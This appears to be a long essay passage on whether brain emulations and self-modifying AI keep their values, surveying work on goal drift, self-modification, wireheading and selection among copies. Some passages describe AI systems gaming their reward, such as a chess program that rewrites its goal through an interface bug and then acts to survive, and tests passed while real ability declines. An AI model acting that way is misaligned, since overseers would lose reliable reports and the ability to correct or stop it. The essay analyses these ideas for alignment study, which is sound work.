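Ethicists may have made too much of such memorable cases. Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, which first appeared in 2018. They found a growing number of theoretical papers about threats to patients' personality and identity, but very few original studies that could show how often such changes occur. This shortage does not show that the changes are rare, because studies that never measured personality before the operation could not have detected them. But with so little evidence about frequency, the Dutch patient's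 case is not a sound basis for estimating the risk of an ordinary tweak.

### From patients to emulations

Patients whose brains have changed provide good evidence that values depend on the physical state of the brain and can change while much of a person's knowledge and intelligence survives. A faithful emulation would share this vulnerability because it would copy whatever causes it in the brain.

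These cases are a poor guide to how often deliberate enhancement would go wrong. Dementia destroys cells regardless of their function, whereas the engineer could choose her changes, try them on copies and undo the ones that failed. More than four in five of the DOMINION patients on agonists had none of the four disorders, so even a drug that acts throughout the reward system leaves most people's behaviour within normal limits. But these treatments aim to restore lost function in a sick brain. The engineer wants abilities that no human brain has had, and redesigning her motivation would go far beyond any change in dose.

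The risk would also be distributed differently among copies of one person than among different people. DOMINION found that compulsive behaviour was more common among patients who were younger, unmarried, smokers or from families with gambling problems, which suggests that some people are much more susceptible than others. A harmful tweak that might affect a minority of a million different people might therefore affect hardly any of a million copies of the engineer, or nearly all of them. A short test on a few copies would be more informative than one on a few strangers, but a mistake would be much more serious.

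### Many changes in a row

Clinical studies usually follow a single change, but an emulation that improved herself would make a long series of them. In a 2020 post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined an AI whose goal is to do good, to improve this goal in a way that is true to its spirit, and then to fulfil the improved version. The AI should in principle be safe, since each new goal inherits the instruction to stay true to the old one, but in practice small errors could add up until the final goal has nothing to do with the first.

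Goertzel asked whether the series of goals might converge, so that late in the process each goal is almost the same as the one before. He sketched a way to measure the distance between goals that refer to themselves, and tentatively concluded that the series might converge. He illustrated this with the Koch snowflake, a shape made by adding smaller and smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first few stages look quite different from one another, but the hundredth stage is nearly indistinguishable from the next.

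This would do little to reassure a human-like mind, which would be near the start of the series. Goertzel found no reason to believe that goals like ours would survive repeated self-modification without drifting radically. A very advanced descendant of the engineer might be confident that its own goals would last, but she might not recognise them.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he proposed giving an AI an additional goal that governs changes to its other goals. Let G(t) be the AI's goals at time t, N the time between one check and the next, and d a measure of the distance between two sets of goals. The AI must try to ensure that

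d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some fixed number c below 1. In other words, each change in its goals must be smaller than the last by at least a fixed ratio. This is a contraction condition. If the first change has size a, the total movement can't exceed

a + ca + c²a + … = a / (1 − c)

Suppose the engineer's goals are a distance of 1 from those of a colleague with whom she has almost nothing in common. If her first change moves her goals by 0.1 and each later change moves them at most half as far as the one before, they will never move more than 0.2 in total. If each change can instead move them up to 0.99 times as far as the one before, the limit is 10, and they could move 6.3 in the first hundred changes. A limit of 10 gives almost no protection, so this ratio must be well below 1 or the first change must be tiny.

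Goertzel also argues that the AI as a whole would then tend towards a single stable pattern, whatever state it started in. He describes his proofs as rough sketches, and this step doesn't follow from the condition, because two people can each gradually stop changing and still have quite different goals. If the argument did work, it would also be an odd way to preserve values, since an honest person and a dishonest one who followed the same procedure would end up alike.

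He expects chance events to keep disturbing the AI's goals, so the changes become small and steady but never quite stop. But the condition compares each new set of goals with the previous one, and nothing pulls them back towards the original. If the engineer's goals moved by 0.01 in a random direction each time, after 10,000 changes they would typically be a distance of 1 from where they began. She could guard against this by comparing herself with a saved copy of her original self, as Shulman's project would.

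Goertzel lists seven ways in which the condition might fail to keep goals stable. For example, the AI might put too little effort into it, or rare shocks might undo years of stability. For an emulation, the hardest problem is probably choosing the measure d, which might leave out something important. In the Koch snowflake, for example, each stage adds only four-ninths as much area as the one before, so the area settles at 1.6 times that of the original triangle. But each stage also makes the outline a third longer, so its length grows without limit and is almost 18 times the original after ten stages. Whether a series of changes converges can therefore depend on the measure. If the engineer measured her goals by how she voted and what she gave to charity, they might look stable even as she lost interest in everyone she knew.

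Goertzel was more optimistic in 2024 than in 2020. He suspected that a human-level AI would often find it fairly easy to move towards stable goals step by step. But he was describing an AI with the condition among its goals. Emulations inherit their goals from people, so they would have to choose to adopt the condition and then try to keep to it. In the same paper, he describes human goals as ambiguous and changeable, and doubts that a precise copy of them would make a coherent set of goals for an AI. His later work therefore offers a rule that emulations could try to follow, but it gives little reason to think they would succeed.

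*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, uses a similar condition but allows for continuing improvement. In its model, if μ is the average gain in quality per round and L is the sensitivity of drift to such gains, expected drift settles at Lμ / (1 − L) when L is below 1. It falls to zero only if improvement stops. With a gain of 0.1 per round, expected drift settles at 0.1 when L is 0.5 and at 9.9 when L is 0.99. When L reaches 1, the model predicts that drift will grow without limit unless something outside the system corrects it.

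Checking every step does not solve the problem either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of changes can each pass a test while what matters gets steadily worse. For example, a program might solve 100 tasks correctly but too slowly to meet the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each revision makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After 50 revisions, without any cheating, the score has risen to 50, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50.

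The engineer's values might fail in the same way, because many of them take a long time to show. A week-long trial could show that she answers messages more promptly after each change, but not that she would no longer look after her sister through a long illness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasional tests with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss. It is still an open question how fast drift can grow when whoever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of those longer tests.

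## Motives for and against changing oneself

If neuroscience advanced far enough, a brain emulation could redesign itself. The risk of losing its current values through a series of changes would be a good reason not to. But a better memory or a faster way of learning would help it with nearly everything it wants, including looking after a family member. The claim that emulations would not remake themselves depends on caution usually outweighing these benefits.

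### Goal preservation

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he explained why they would be careful when doing so. A mind that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better for the rest of its existence, but if the change subtly alters its goals, the mind may work against its present goals for just as long. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Agents will therefore want to understand themselves in detail before they change anything. They will also usually protect their goals, a tendency known as goal preservation, because those goals are more likely to be met if their later selves share them.

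Goal preservation gives an agent a reason not to change its goals, but no reason to leave the rest of its mind alone. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects autonomous systems eventually to redesign themselves completely to serve their original goals. An emulation has a reason to hold back only because she can't tell which changes would leave her goals intact. If Byrnes is right that human drives sit in a small and separate part of the brain, she might one day know enough to rebuild much of the rest without worrying that her goals would change.

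Omohundro also doubts that a simple dislike of self-modification would stop an agent for long. An AI that felt sick at the thought of editing its own code could build another system to do the thinking it couldn't do itself. The engineer might likewise refuse to alter her own brain but design a new mind instead.

Sometimes an agent has a reason to change its own goals. Omohundro credits Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and shows it to its enemies, who then leave it alone. An agent that has become very poor might accept payment to care about a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that such bargains work only if others can see, at least partly, that the agent's goals have changed.

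An emulated worker could easily have a motive to change her own goals. Suppose her company will delete her unless she lets it make her more loyal. Judged by her present goals, deletion scores 2 and life as a more loyal employee scores 8, so she agrees. The company makes the change itself, so it can see that her goals have changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for motives like hers. The test caps the value of changing one's goals at the value of keeping them and checks whether the best choice stays the same. With the 8 capped at 2, she would no longer have any reason to agree, so her own goals motivated her to alter them.

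### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent has a utility function, u, which scores whatever happens from 0 to 1. At each step, it chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In simplified form, it looks for the choice with the highest value of

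Q = expected u(what happens next) + γ × (value of everything after that)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. The question is which utility function the agent should put into this formula, the one it has now or the one it is about to have. It also has to predict how it will behave afterwards.

A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees that changing itself will change how it acts. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present goals but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change how it acts.

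Suppose someone offers the engineer an edit that would make her care only about solving number puzzles, at which she would be brilliant. A life of puzzles would score 1 by her present goals and 100 by the goals the edit would install. If she refuses, her life would score 10 by her present goals.

| Type of agent | Score it gives the edit | Score it gives staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | 10 | Refuses |
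| Hedonistic | 100 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

The ignorant agent rates both options 10 because it assumes it would go on working and phoning its sister either way. It might accept the edit for a trivial reason, or by accident, and end up with a life that scores 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, so it doesn't have to be forbidden from modifying itself and can still make itself faster. A hedonistic agent, however, does best by installing a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to replace its goal of winning with one that is always satisfied. In the worst case, the program's only aim would be to survive so that it keeps getting a perfect score, and it might be hard to stop.

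The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, but the engineer doesn't know this. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues list three requirements of the argument for goal preservation. The agent must imagine possible futures and evaluate them by its current goals, it must be able to predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, and its goals must not themselves favour changing.

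### Which agent a person resembles

People behave like each of these agents at different times. A father who refuses a pill that would make him happy to neglect his children is judging the offer realistically, even though he would be delighted with it afterwards. Someone who takes up smoking because he is sure he can stop next year has ignored how nicotine will affect his later choices. A person who drinks to feel better, without caring whether his life has improved, comes close to the hedonistic agent.

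People also often want to change themselves. Some addicts want to be rid of their cravings, for example, and some people enter a monastery or try to become more patient. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent whose goals were supposed to develop as it learned would want to switch that learning off to keep its original goals. Few adults wish they had locked in the goals they had at fifteen. People are therefore probably less inclined to preserve their goals than Omohundro's agents are, and an emulation would inherit this trait.

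The clearest temptation for a hedonistic mind is wireheading, which means altering one's own reward or motivation system so that it registers success without the original goals being met. The name comes from experiments on rats. According to The Next Web (2021), the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats' brains in 1953 and let them stimulate themselves by pulling a lever. Omohundro writes that rats with such wires refused food and sex and kept pressing the lever. Everitt and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for tampering with the evidence or reward that reaches an agent from outside, and treat rewriting one's goals separately, though an emulation could do either.

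Whether a mind is vulnerable to satisfying its goals by editing itself depends on what those goals are. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. If its goal is a high number in the register, it can raise the number without playing chess, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. The engineer has goals of both kinds, because she wants her sister to be well and also wants to stop worrying about her. An edit that removed the worry would satisfy only the second wish, but she might accept it on a night when the worry was severe.

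Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, notes that people can already fake the brain's reward signals with drugs and electrodes. But there is little evidence on human wireheading. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* says that only a few accidental cases are known, involving only some of the brain's reward centres. It also mentions experiments where depressed people stimulated themselves only while they were depressed, which suggests that some people can use such a device without using it compulsively. An emulation would have easier access to its reward signals than any of these patients, and no biological body that could fail from an overdose.

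If emulations wireheaded themselves into permanent bliss, that would refute the idea that they keep their values, but it wouldn't start an explosion of self-improvement. A blissful emulated engineer would have little reason to become cleverer, and her employer would probably replace her with a saved copy. Much milder edits may be more dangerous. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes someone who finds permanent bliss unappealing but, on a bad day, edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so he makes another small edit.

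### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* has the best-known version of this problem. Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives, and then he gets the same offer again.

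The original Gandhi might think it safe to stop after five pills, but by the time he decides about the sixth, he will mind violence slightly less. If each version of him is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent worse than he already is, none of them will ever want to stop. If each pill removes 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance to use violence, half of it is left after 69 pills and about 37 per cent (0.99^100) after 100. If each pill removes 1 per cent of the original amount, none is left after 100.

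A realistic agent in Everitt's sense would foresee this. It would judge the whole series of pills that it and its later selves would take by its present horror of killing, so it would refuse the first pill unless it could make sure of stopping. Alexander suggests a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits himself to in advance. For example, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would be told to destroy them if Gandhi ever takes a sixth pill.

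The engineer could set up a stronger safeguard than Gandhi's. Before the first edit, she could save a copy of herself and arrange that nobody may change her brain further without the copy's consent. The copy is never edited, so the copy's standards don't slip. This would work as long as the company respected the arrangement, though the copy would gradually lose touch with the engineer's life. Later versions of the engineer would also have a motive to bypass the copy.

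People make mistakes even when they can see what is coming, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked how much this matters. They took Everitt's realistic agent and let each of its choices fall short of the best one by up to a small amount, ε. After t steps in which the agent could modify itself, its loss of future value can be as large as

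ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the whole of what it could have achieved, which is 1 / (1 − γ). Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so that each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The most it can achieve is then 10. The possible loss begins at 0.01, doubles about every seven steps, and reaches the full 10 at step 67.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. It counts harm 50 steps ahead at about half a per cent of its real size, so an edit that looks only trivially worse than the best option can be disastrous later. Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs, because these agents never accept a change that looks worse to them. With the same numbers, such an agent loses at most 0.2 from an error of 0.01 in its goals, however long it runs.

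These are worst cases, and the model doesn't estimate how likely they are. But it implies that even near-perfect caution gives no guarantee, and human caution is far from perfect. People don't discount the future consistently, for example. Alexander describes sitting down to a computer game and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight, and again at ten past, another ten minutes of play seems worth more than ten minutes' sleep, and he is still playing at sunrise.

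### Choosing to become someone else

The puzzle edit was easy to judge because the engineer had scores for both lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some choices no one can have such scores. In her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand it until you have done it. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like beforehand and it also changes what you care about. She thinks that having a child is often like this. In such cases, you lack the information to decide by comparing what each life would be like for you.

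Many philosophers think L. A. Paul exaggerates how little people can know about a transformative experience before having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. Rebecca Chan, who wrote the entry, finds such replies least convincing for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense. Redesigning how a mind learns or wants things would probably be at least as extreme.

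An emulation can have a copy of herself try a change first, which gives her information that nobody deciding whether to let Dracula make them a vampire can get. This partly answers a difficulty that the philosopher Sarah Moss raises about relying on strangers' experiences. Strangers may always differ from the person deciding in some way that matters, but a copy made that morning hardly differs from the emulation. In Moss's example, if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it so. But if only a tenth of those who decline an epidural say this, and she plans to decline one, the first figure doesn't apply to her.

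But the copy's testimony is unreliable for the same reason as the vampires'. Paul wonders whether Dracula's kiss has twisted their desires, and a copy who now lives for puzzles will sincerely recommend the edit. The engineer also can't settle the matter by trying the edit herself and then restoring her saved version, because that version won't remember what the new life was like.

A person's uncertainty about how a change would affect her isn't an argument for staying as she is, because, as Paul points out, if she declines she doesn't know what she is missing. Uncertainty deters people who dislike risk but attracts those who are curious, and many people emigrate, enlist or have children without knowing how it will change them.

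Fear of ceasing to be oneself is a different motive from goal preservation, and in one respect a stronger one, because it can lead someone to refuse even changes that are safe for her values. Suppose an edit would make the engineer much better at helping her sister but would also change her temperament and sense of humour. By her present goals, accepting the edit scores 20 and refusing it scores 10. A realistic agent would accept, but the engineer might refuse because she fears that the woman helping her sister would no longer be her.

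Many emulations may not strongly fear becoming someone else. Anyone who agreed to be scanned has already accepted a stranger change than most people ever face, so the first emulations will probably worry less than average about changing. The fear also depends on noticing an abrupt change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes a person little by little. A smile, a coffee and a dinner aren't transformative, but decades later the person has a life they couldn't have imagined. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, likewise argue that many transformative experiences arise gradually. Someone who would refuse to become a different person in an afternoon might become one over thirty years without ever having to decide whether to.

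### Salib's argument from fear

The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs have a further reason not to improve themselves. People fear advanced AI because it might have goals that conflict with theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI considering building an improved version of itself should fear that version for the same reason.

A new version given the same instructions might still end up with different goals. Salib imagines an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. They rewarded it whenever it bent metal into the right shape, so it may have come to care about bending metal rather than about paper clips. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see it as a dangerous rival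 for metal.

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on three capabilities and the order in which it gains them: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version, which means ensuring that the new version shares its goals. An AI that can align its successors before it can build them will improve itself as soon as it can. An AI that can improve itself before it recognises the risk will start, then stop when it understands the danger unless it has solved alignment by then. An AI that recognises the risk first will wait until it can do the other two.

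Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, to improve themselves second, and to align the improved systems last. An AI that deliberately improves itself must already understand what goals are and that a more capable system might pursue different ones, which is all it needs to see the risk. Alignment should be harder than improvement, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with particular goals. Human experience fits this order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. AI's continued improvement since 2024 is a poor test of this prediction, because companies have been deciding what to build.

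Parts of the argument fit an emulation very well. She would recognise the risk from her first day, since she could already follow the argument before the scan. Salib calls human goals complex, ill-defined and "non-self-transparent", so she couldn't write hers down for a successor. An ordinary AI would also struggle to do this, because he thinks the goals it learns are unreadable too, spread across billions of numbers. But it can at least find the formula its makers used to train it, and she has no equivalent.

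The argument against self-modification is weaker when the engineer changes herself gradually and doesn't build a successor. Salib's paper-clip maker has to train a new system or retrain itself, and either could produce a system with different goals. If the engineer adds some memory and keeps the rest of her brain, she will still care about most of the same things, and she won't have created a rival who might take her resources. She can also compare herself with a saved copy. These safeguards are imperfect, but she can find one small change acceptable without a general solution to alignment.

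His argument may also apply too widely. He thinks an AI might develop new and conflicting goals even if it only moved to faster hardware, and he gives a very fast brain emulation as an example of a mind that would become very different from its original. If the worry about such changes were enough to stop people, the engineer would refuse to run any faster, and many people would refuse a demanding new job.

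The greatest difficulty is that, by Salib's own account, people fear advanced AI and are building it anyway. He blames a race in which each company or country expects the others to continue. He hopes that AIs could escape such a race, because they could show one another their code or because identical copies could predict one another's actions. Emulations could use the second method but not the first, since nobody can verify a promise by inspecting a table of connections. A society of emulations copied from many different people would therefore face much the same race that people do, as well as pressure from rival AI. Because emulations think like people, human behaviour is better evidence about them than about any other AI.

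### One volunteer is enough

Critics of the motive premise reply that even if most people would refuse to let anyone redesign their minds, a company needs only one person who agrees and can then copy that person.

If one person in 10,000 would consent to drastic alteration, a random group of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of 50,000 has more than a 99 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance that nobody in a group of a million would consent, fewer than about one person in 20 million must be willing. A company could also advertise for volunteers instead of choosing people at random. Even if only one person in a million were willing, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world, and doubling the number of copies twenty times would turn one volunteer into more than a million.

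People would not have to be reckless to agree to such changes. Some may agree quite easily to changes in a copy of themselves because they feel that what happens to the copy doesn't happen to them. Others may be devoted to a cause, or curious. Many more would agree because they were poor, if wages fall as far as Hanson expects and the alternative to being altered is being switched off. People who would otherwise have refused may also agree because, as Sotala puts it, "If you don't do it, then someone else will".

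Copying also helps the company get a volunteer's consent repeatedly. She may change her mind the day after agreeing to an experiment, and an altered copy of her may refuse a second alteration. But the company can save a copy of her at the moment she agrees, and start again from that copy whenever it wants to try a different change. She will probably agree each time, since she has had no time to reconsider.

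Even with willing volunteers, the alterations might not work. If brains are too complex or interconnected to redesign, having more volunteers won't help. Laws could also forbid the experiments, though a ban would have to hold everywhere.

Reluctance could still matter while there are few emulations. If the first project scans only ten people and chooses them for their caution, so that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of consenting to radical modification, there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of them will. This would give the project some time, but only until another group could scan people too.

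## Value drift without redesign

Suppose the engineer turns down every edit and nobody alters a copy of her. The fourth premise implies that her values will then stay roughly human. But she goes on learning, as everyone does, and she lives in conditions that no human has ever lived in. Her employer also decides how many copies of her to run. Any of these could change what emulations care about, even if every brain keeps the design it had on the day of the scan.

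### How learning changes what a mind wants

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), use the term motivation drift for a change in what an agent wants, as when a person comes to like mushrooms. They trace it to how human brains learn from rewards. Anything that reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, so a child who learns that money buys sweets may grow into an adult who wants money without having any purchase in mind. This lets people work for years towards distant benefits, but it also leads them to redecorate and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

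An agent can also start to behave differently because its understanding of the world has changed, even though its goals are the same. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. Someone who has always protected pets might decide that cows are pets too, and start protecting them.

The other two kinds of change in their classification are deliberate. In motivation hacking, an agent wireheads by altering its own motivation system. In representation hacking, the agent leaves that system alone but changes what it perceives or believes so that its goals seem to be met. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate some because that is easier than looking after live ones.

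Representation hacking would be easier for emulations than for other people, because they already live in a simulated world. If the engineer missed her sister, the company could give her a simulated sister who always had time to talk. She would know the difference at first. But Herd and colleagues expect value to spread by association from real things to good simulations, so after some years she might care more about the simulated sister than the real one.

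### Why guarding against one change invites another

People who build an AI from scratch could prevent motivation drift by giving it a fixed goal and never letting it value anything else for its own sake. Before each action, the AI would have to predict the results and check them against the goal. Herd and colleagues argue that this makes representation drift more dangerous, because the AI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it interprets that goal. An AI built to make diamonds, defined by its programmers as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, might misapply the definition once it learned about quarks. One built to make people happy might eventually conclude that it should force heroin on them.

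Humans seem less vulnerable to this, because many of their values no longer depend on the reasons that first led to them. A Christian who has helped the poor for years because God commands it will often keep helping them if he loses his faith, because he now cares about doing so for its own sake. The mechanism that lets people's goals drift therefore also protects those goals when their beliefs change.

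Relying on learned associations leaves people more open to hacking. Someone who has enjoyed many new pleasures is attracted to the idea of another, even one from a wireheading machine. An agent could resist by predicting the results of every choice, as Everitt's realistic agent does, but this takes far more computation, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an AI would use quick associations to choose what to think about and full predictions to choose what to do.

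Byrnes finds a similar dilemma in brain-inspired AI. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. If someone tells the engineer that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, she learns a fact but her desires stay the same. If she tries rock climbing and loves it, she gains a new desire. If an AI keeps updating its desires, they match its reward more and more closely, and it comes to want even the ways of earning reward that its builders never intended. If the builders stop the updates, the AI may later understand the world so differently that its old desires no longer clearly apply to anything. Byrnes sees no good solution.

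The engineer can't choose between these designs, because the scan gave her a human motivation system. Her goals should therefore survive a change of beliefs fairly well but shift gradually with experience. She can partly control this shift by choosing which experiences to seek out. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. But this works only when she can foresee how an experience will change her, and she may not expect a simulated sister to do so.

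### Loosemore's many weak motives

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks that a mind can resist sudden changes if its motivation depends on a great many things at once. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues against the idea that a very intelligent AI told to make people happy might put them all on dopamine drips. He thinks this could happen only in an AI that reasons towards explicit goals and never doubts its conclusions. He contrasts it with a mind made of many simple elements that keep adjusting to one another, where each connection is a weak constraint that the others can override. In such a mind, the idea that happiness means a dopamine drip would conflict with much else that the mind knew and valued, such as the fact that people hate being drugged by force. He said that about seven billion people had minds of this kind and that no logical AI worked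 at a human level.

Herd and colleagues read Loosemore as saying that so many concepts carry value that a change in any one of them hardly moves the average. Having many weak motives would protect a person against isolated mistakes, but would do little against steady pressure in one direction. Suppose the engineer's love for her sister rests on 100 equally strong associations, such as shared jokes and childhood memories. If each one randomly grows or shrinks by 10 per cent in a year, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by only about 1 per cent (10 divided by the square root of 100). But if something in her new life weakens every association by 10 per cent a year, the total also falls by 10 per cent a year, and half of it is gone in under seven years.

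Loosemore's seven billion examples have also all lived ordinary human lives, and few have had to revise their picture of the world as drastically as an emulation might. Even losing one's faith may be a mild change by comparison. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) quotes Wei Dai's argument that a world of gods, people and matter isn't very different from a world of people and matter. An emulation would have to get used to being a program that others can pause, duplicate or delete. Many human values depend on ideas about death and about being one person, and nobody knows what happens to those values when the ideas no longer apply.

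### Conditions no human has lived in

At a thousand times human speed, the engineer would wait 19 years of her own time between her sister's weekly visits. If her sister paused for a minute to find a word, the engineer would wait nearly 17 hours. She could slow down for the visits, but years would pass for her colleagues while she was away. Her friendships with people outside would probably fade, as they do when someone emigrates and stops writing, and she would come to care mostly about emulations that run at her own speed. If she did not foresee this and would have refused the faster hardware had she known, then a faster computer and ordinary forgetting were enough to cause value drift.

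At that speed, she could also live through five hundred years in six months. No human has lived even a third as long, so there is no evidence about what a human mind values after so much experience. Studies of old people are a poor guide because their brains have aged as well as gained experience, whereas an emulation's brain need not age.

In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, the economist Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, predicts that emulations would not stay sane long enough for any of this to matter. He argues that human minds evolved for the life of Stone Age foragers and already do badly in offices, and he puts severe depression at 15 per cent of people in developed countries. Life without a body would be a far greater change than the move from foraging to desk work. A company could simulate a good diet, sunlight and exercise, but it might overlook thousands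 of other factors for each one it remembered. Dourado accepts that people may one day copy a mind into a computer, but he expects the copy to go insane without doing any useful work.

Dourado's own figure of 15 per cent counts against so strong a conclusion, because it implies that 85 per cent of people are not severely depressed in an environment that nobody designed for their minds. People paralysed from the neck down lose most of the feeling in their bodies and don't generally go insane, though hormones and some nerve signals still reach their brains. A company could also give an emulation a simulated body and improve it whenever she complained. Dourado is right that the simulation would probably leave something out, but a fault that drove her mad within a week would be obvious. A missing signal that left her sane but slightly less fond of people would be much harder to notice, and the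 company might see no need to fix it.

Isolation might change her values as well as make her unhappy. In a debate Byrnes writes with himself about whether human decency lasts without other people, the pessimist says that people "go off the rails" without social contact. Long solitary confinement does seem to harm many prisoners. But prisoners are an unusual group, and the harm doctors report is mostly to mental health, which is different from a lasting change in what someone ultimately cares about.

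Byrnes's theory of compassion suggests that it would survive isolation. He proposes that the brainstem has innate detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch, and that the brain learns whom to feel compassion for only while these detectors are responding. This learning stops when nobody is present, so a person doesn't unlearn compassion by being alone. But if the engineer spent her days among simulated people with convincing faces, her detectors would respond to them and the learning would continue. If she got used to ignoring their distress because no one was really suffering, she might also ignore the distress of people who were. Byrnes presents the theory as a sketch, so both predictions are uncertain.

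The other danger is sudden power, because an engineer who could run a million fast copies of herself might become more powerful than any government within weeks. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feels ashamed. His pessimist argues that someone too powerful to be caught would lose this restraint. His optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when no one would find out, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed "pretty sane and humble". Byrnes concludes that some decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

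One statesman is weak evidence, especially since Byrnes grants that his power was never absolute. The many rulers who behaved appallingly are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them wanted power and fought for it, so they may have been ruthless before they gained it. The engineer never sought power, which is in her favour, but she would also have no practice in using it and might face no court or rival able to restrain her.

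### When employers choose whom to copy

A population's values can change even if nobody in it changes her mind. Imagine that one emulation in a thousand is content to work without leisure, and that the number of copies of such workers grows 5 per cent faster each day than the number of everyone else. After t days,

ratio of contented workers to others = (1/999) × 1.05^t

They make up half the population after 142 days and 99 per cent after 236. If their advantage is only 1 per cent a day, they take 694 days to reach half, which is roughly as long as Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last. Human populations change far more slowly, because a generation takes decades and children differ from their parents, whereas a copied emulation starts with exactly the same attitudes as her original.

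Hanson expects selection to favour people with attitudes that were once common. Dourado reports that Hanson distinguishes foragers' values from farmers' values, and thinks rich societies have been drifting back towards foragers' values as social pressure weakens. Farming societies prized hard work and obedience to rules, and Hanson speculates that an economy of emulations would have more use for such values. These are still human values, but many people alive today wouldn't want to live by them.

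Shulman expects selection to produce self-sacrificing groups of related emulations, which he calls superorganisms. People work far better at some times than at others, so a company could save an emulated engineer at her most productive moment. Whenever a short job came in, it would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The practice requires workers who accept deletion, because those who wanted to live on would try to escape.

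He thinks some people would accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country might do so many times over, as long as another copy could take up her commitments. Once competition had driven wages down to the cost of the hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let workers who accepted deletion outbid the others for the computers they all need to stay alive. Some countries could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed it would soon be much more powerful.

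War could also favour superorganisms. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. Ordinary people would be terrified of those odds. A superorganism could rebuild the lost members from saved copies, so it would have less reason to hold back.

Copies this short-lived would hardly drift through learning, but the result could still be far from what the engineer cares about. They would all start from her state at half past nine on that Tuesday, when she was absorbed in a problem and not thinking about her sister. Each of a billion copies would love the sister as much as the engineer does, but the company would delete each copy before it thought of calling her.

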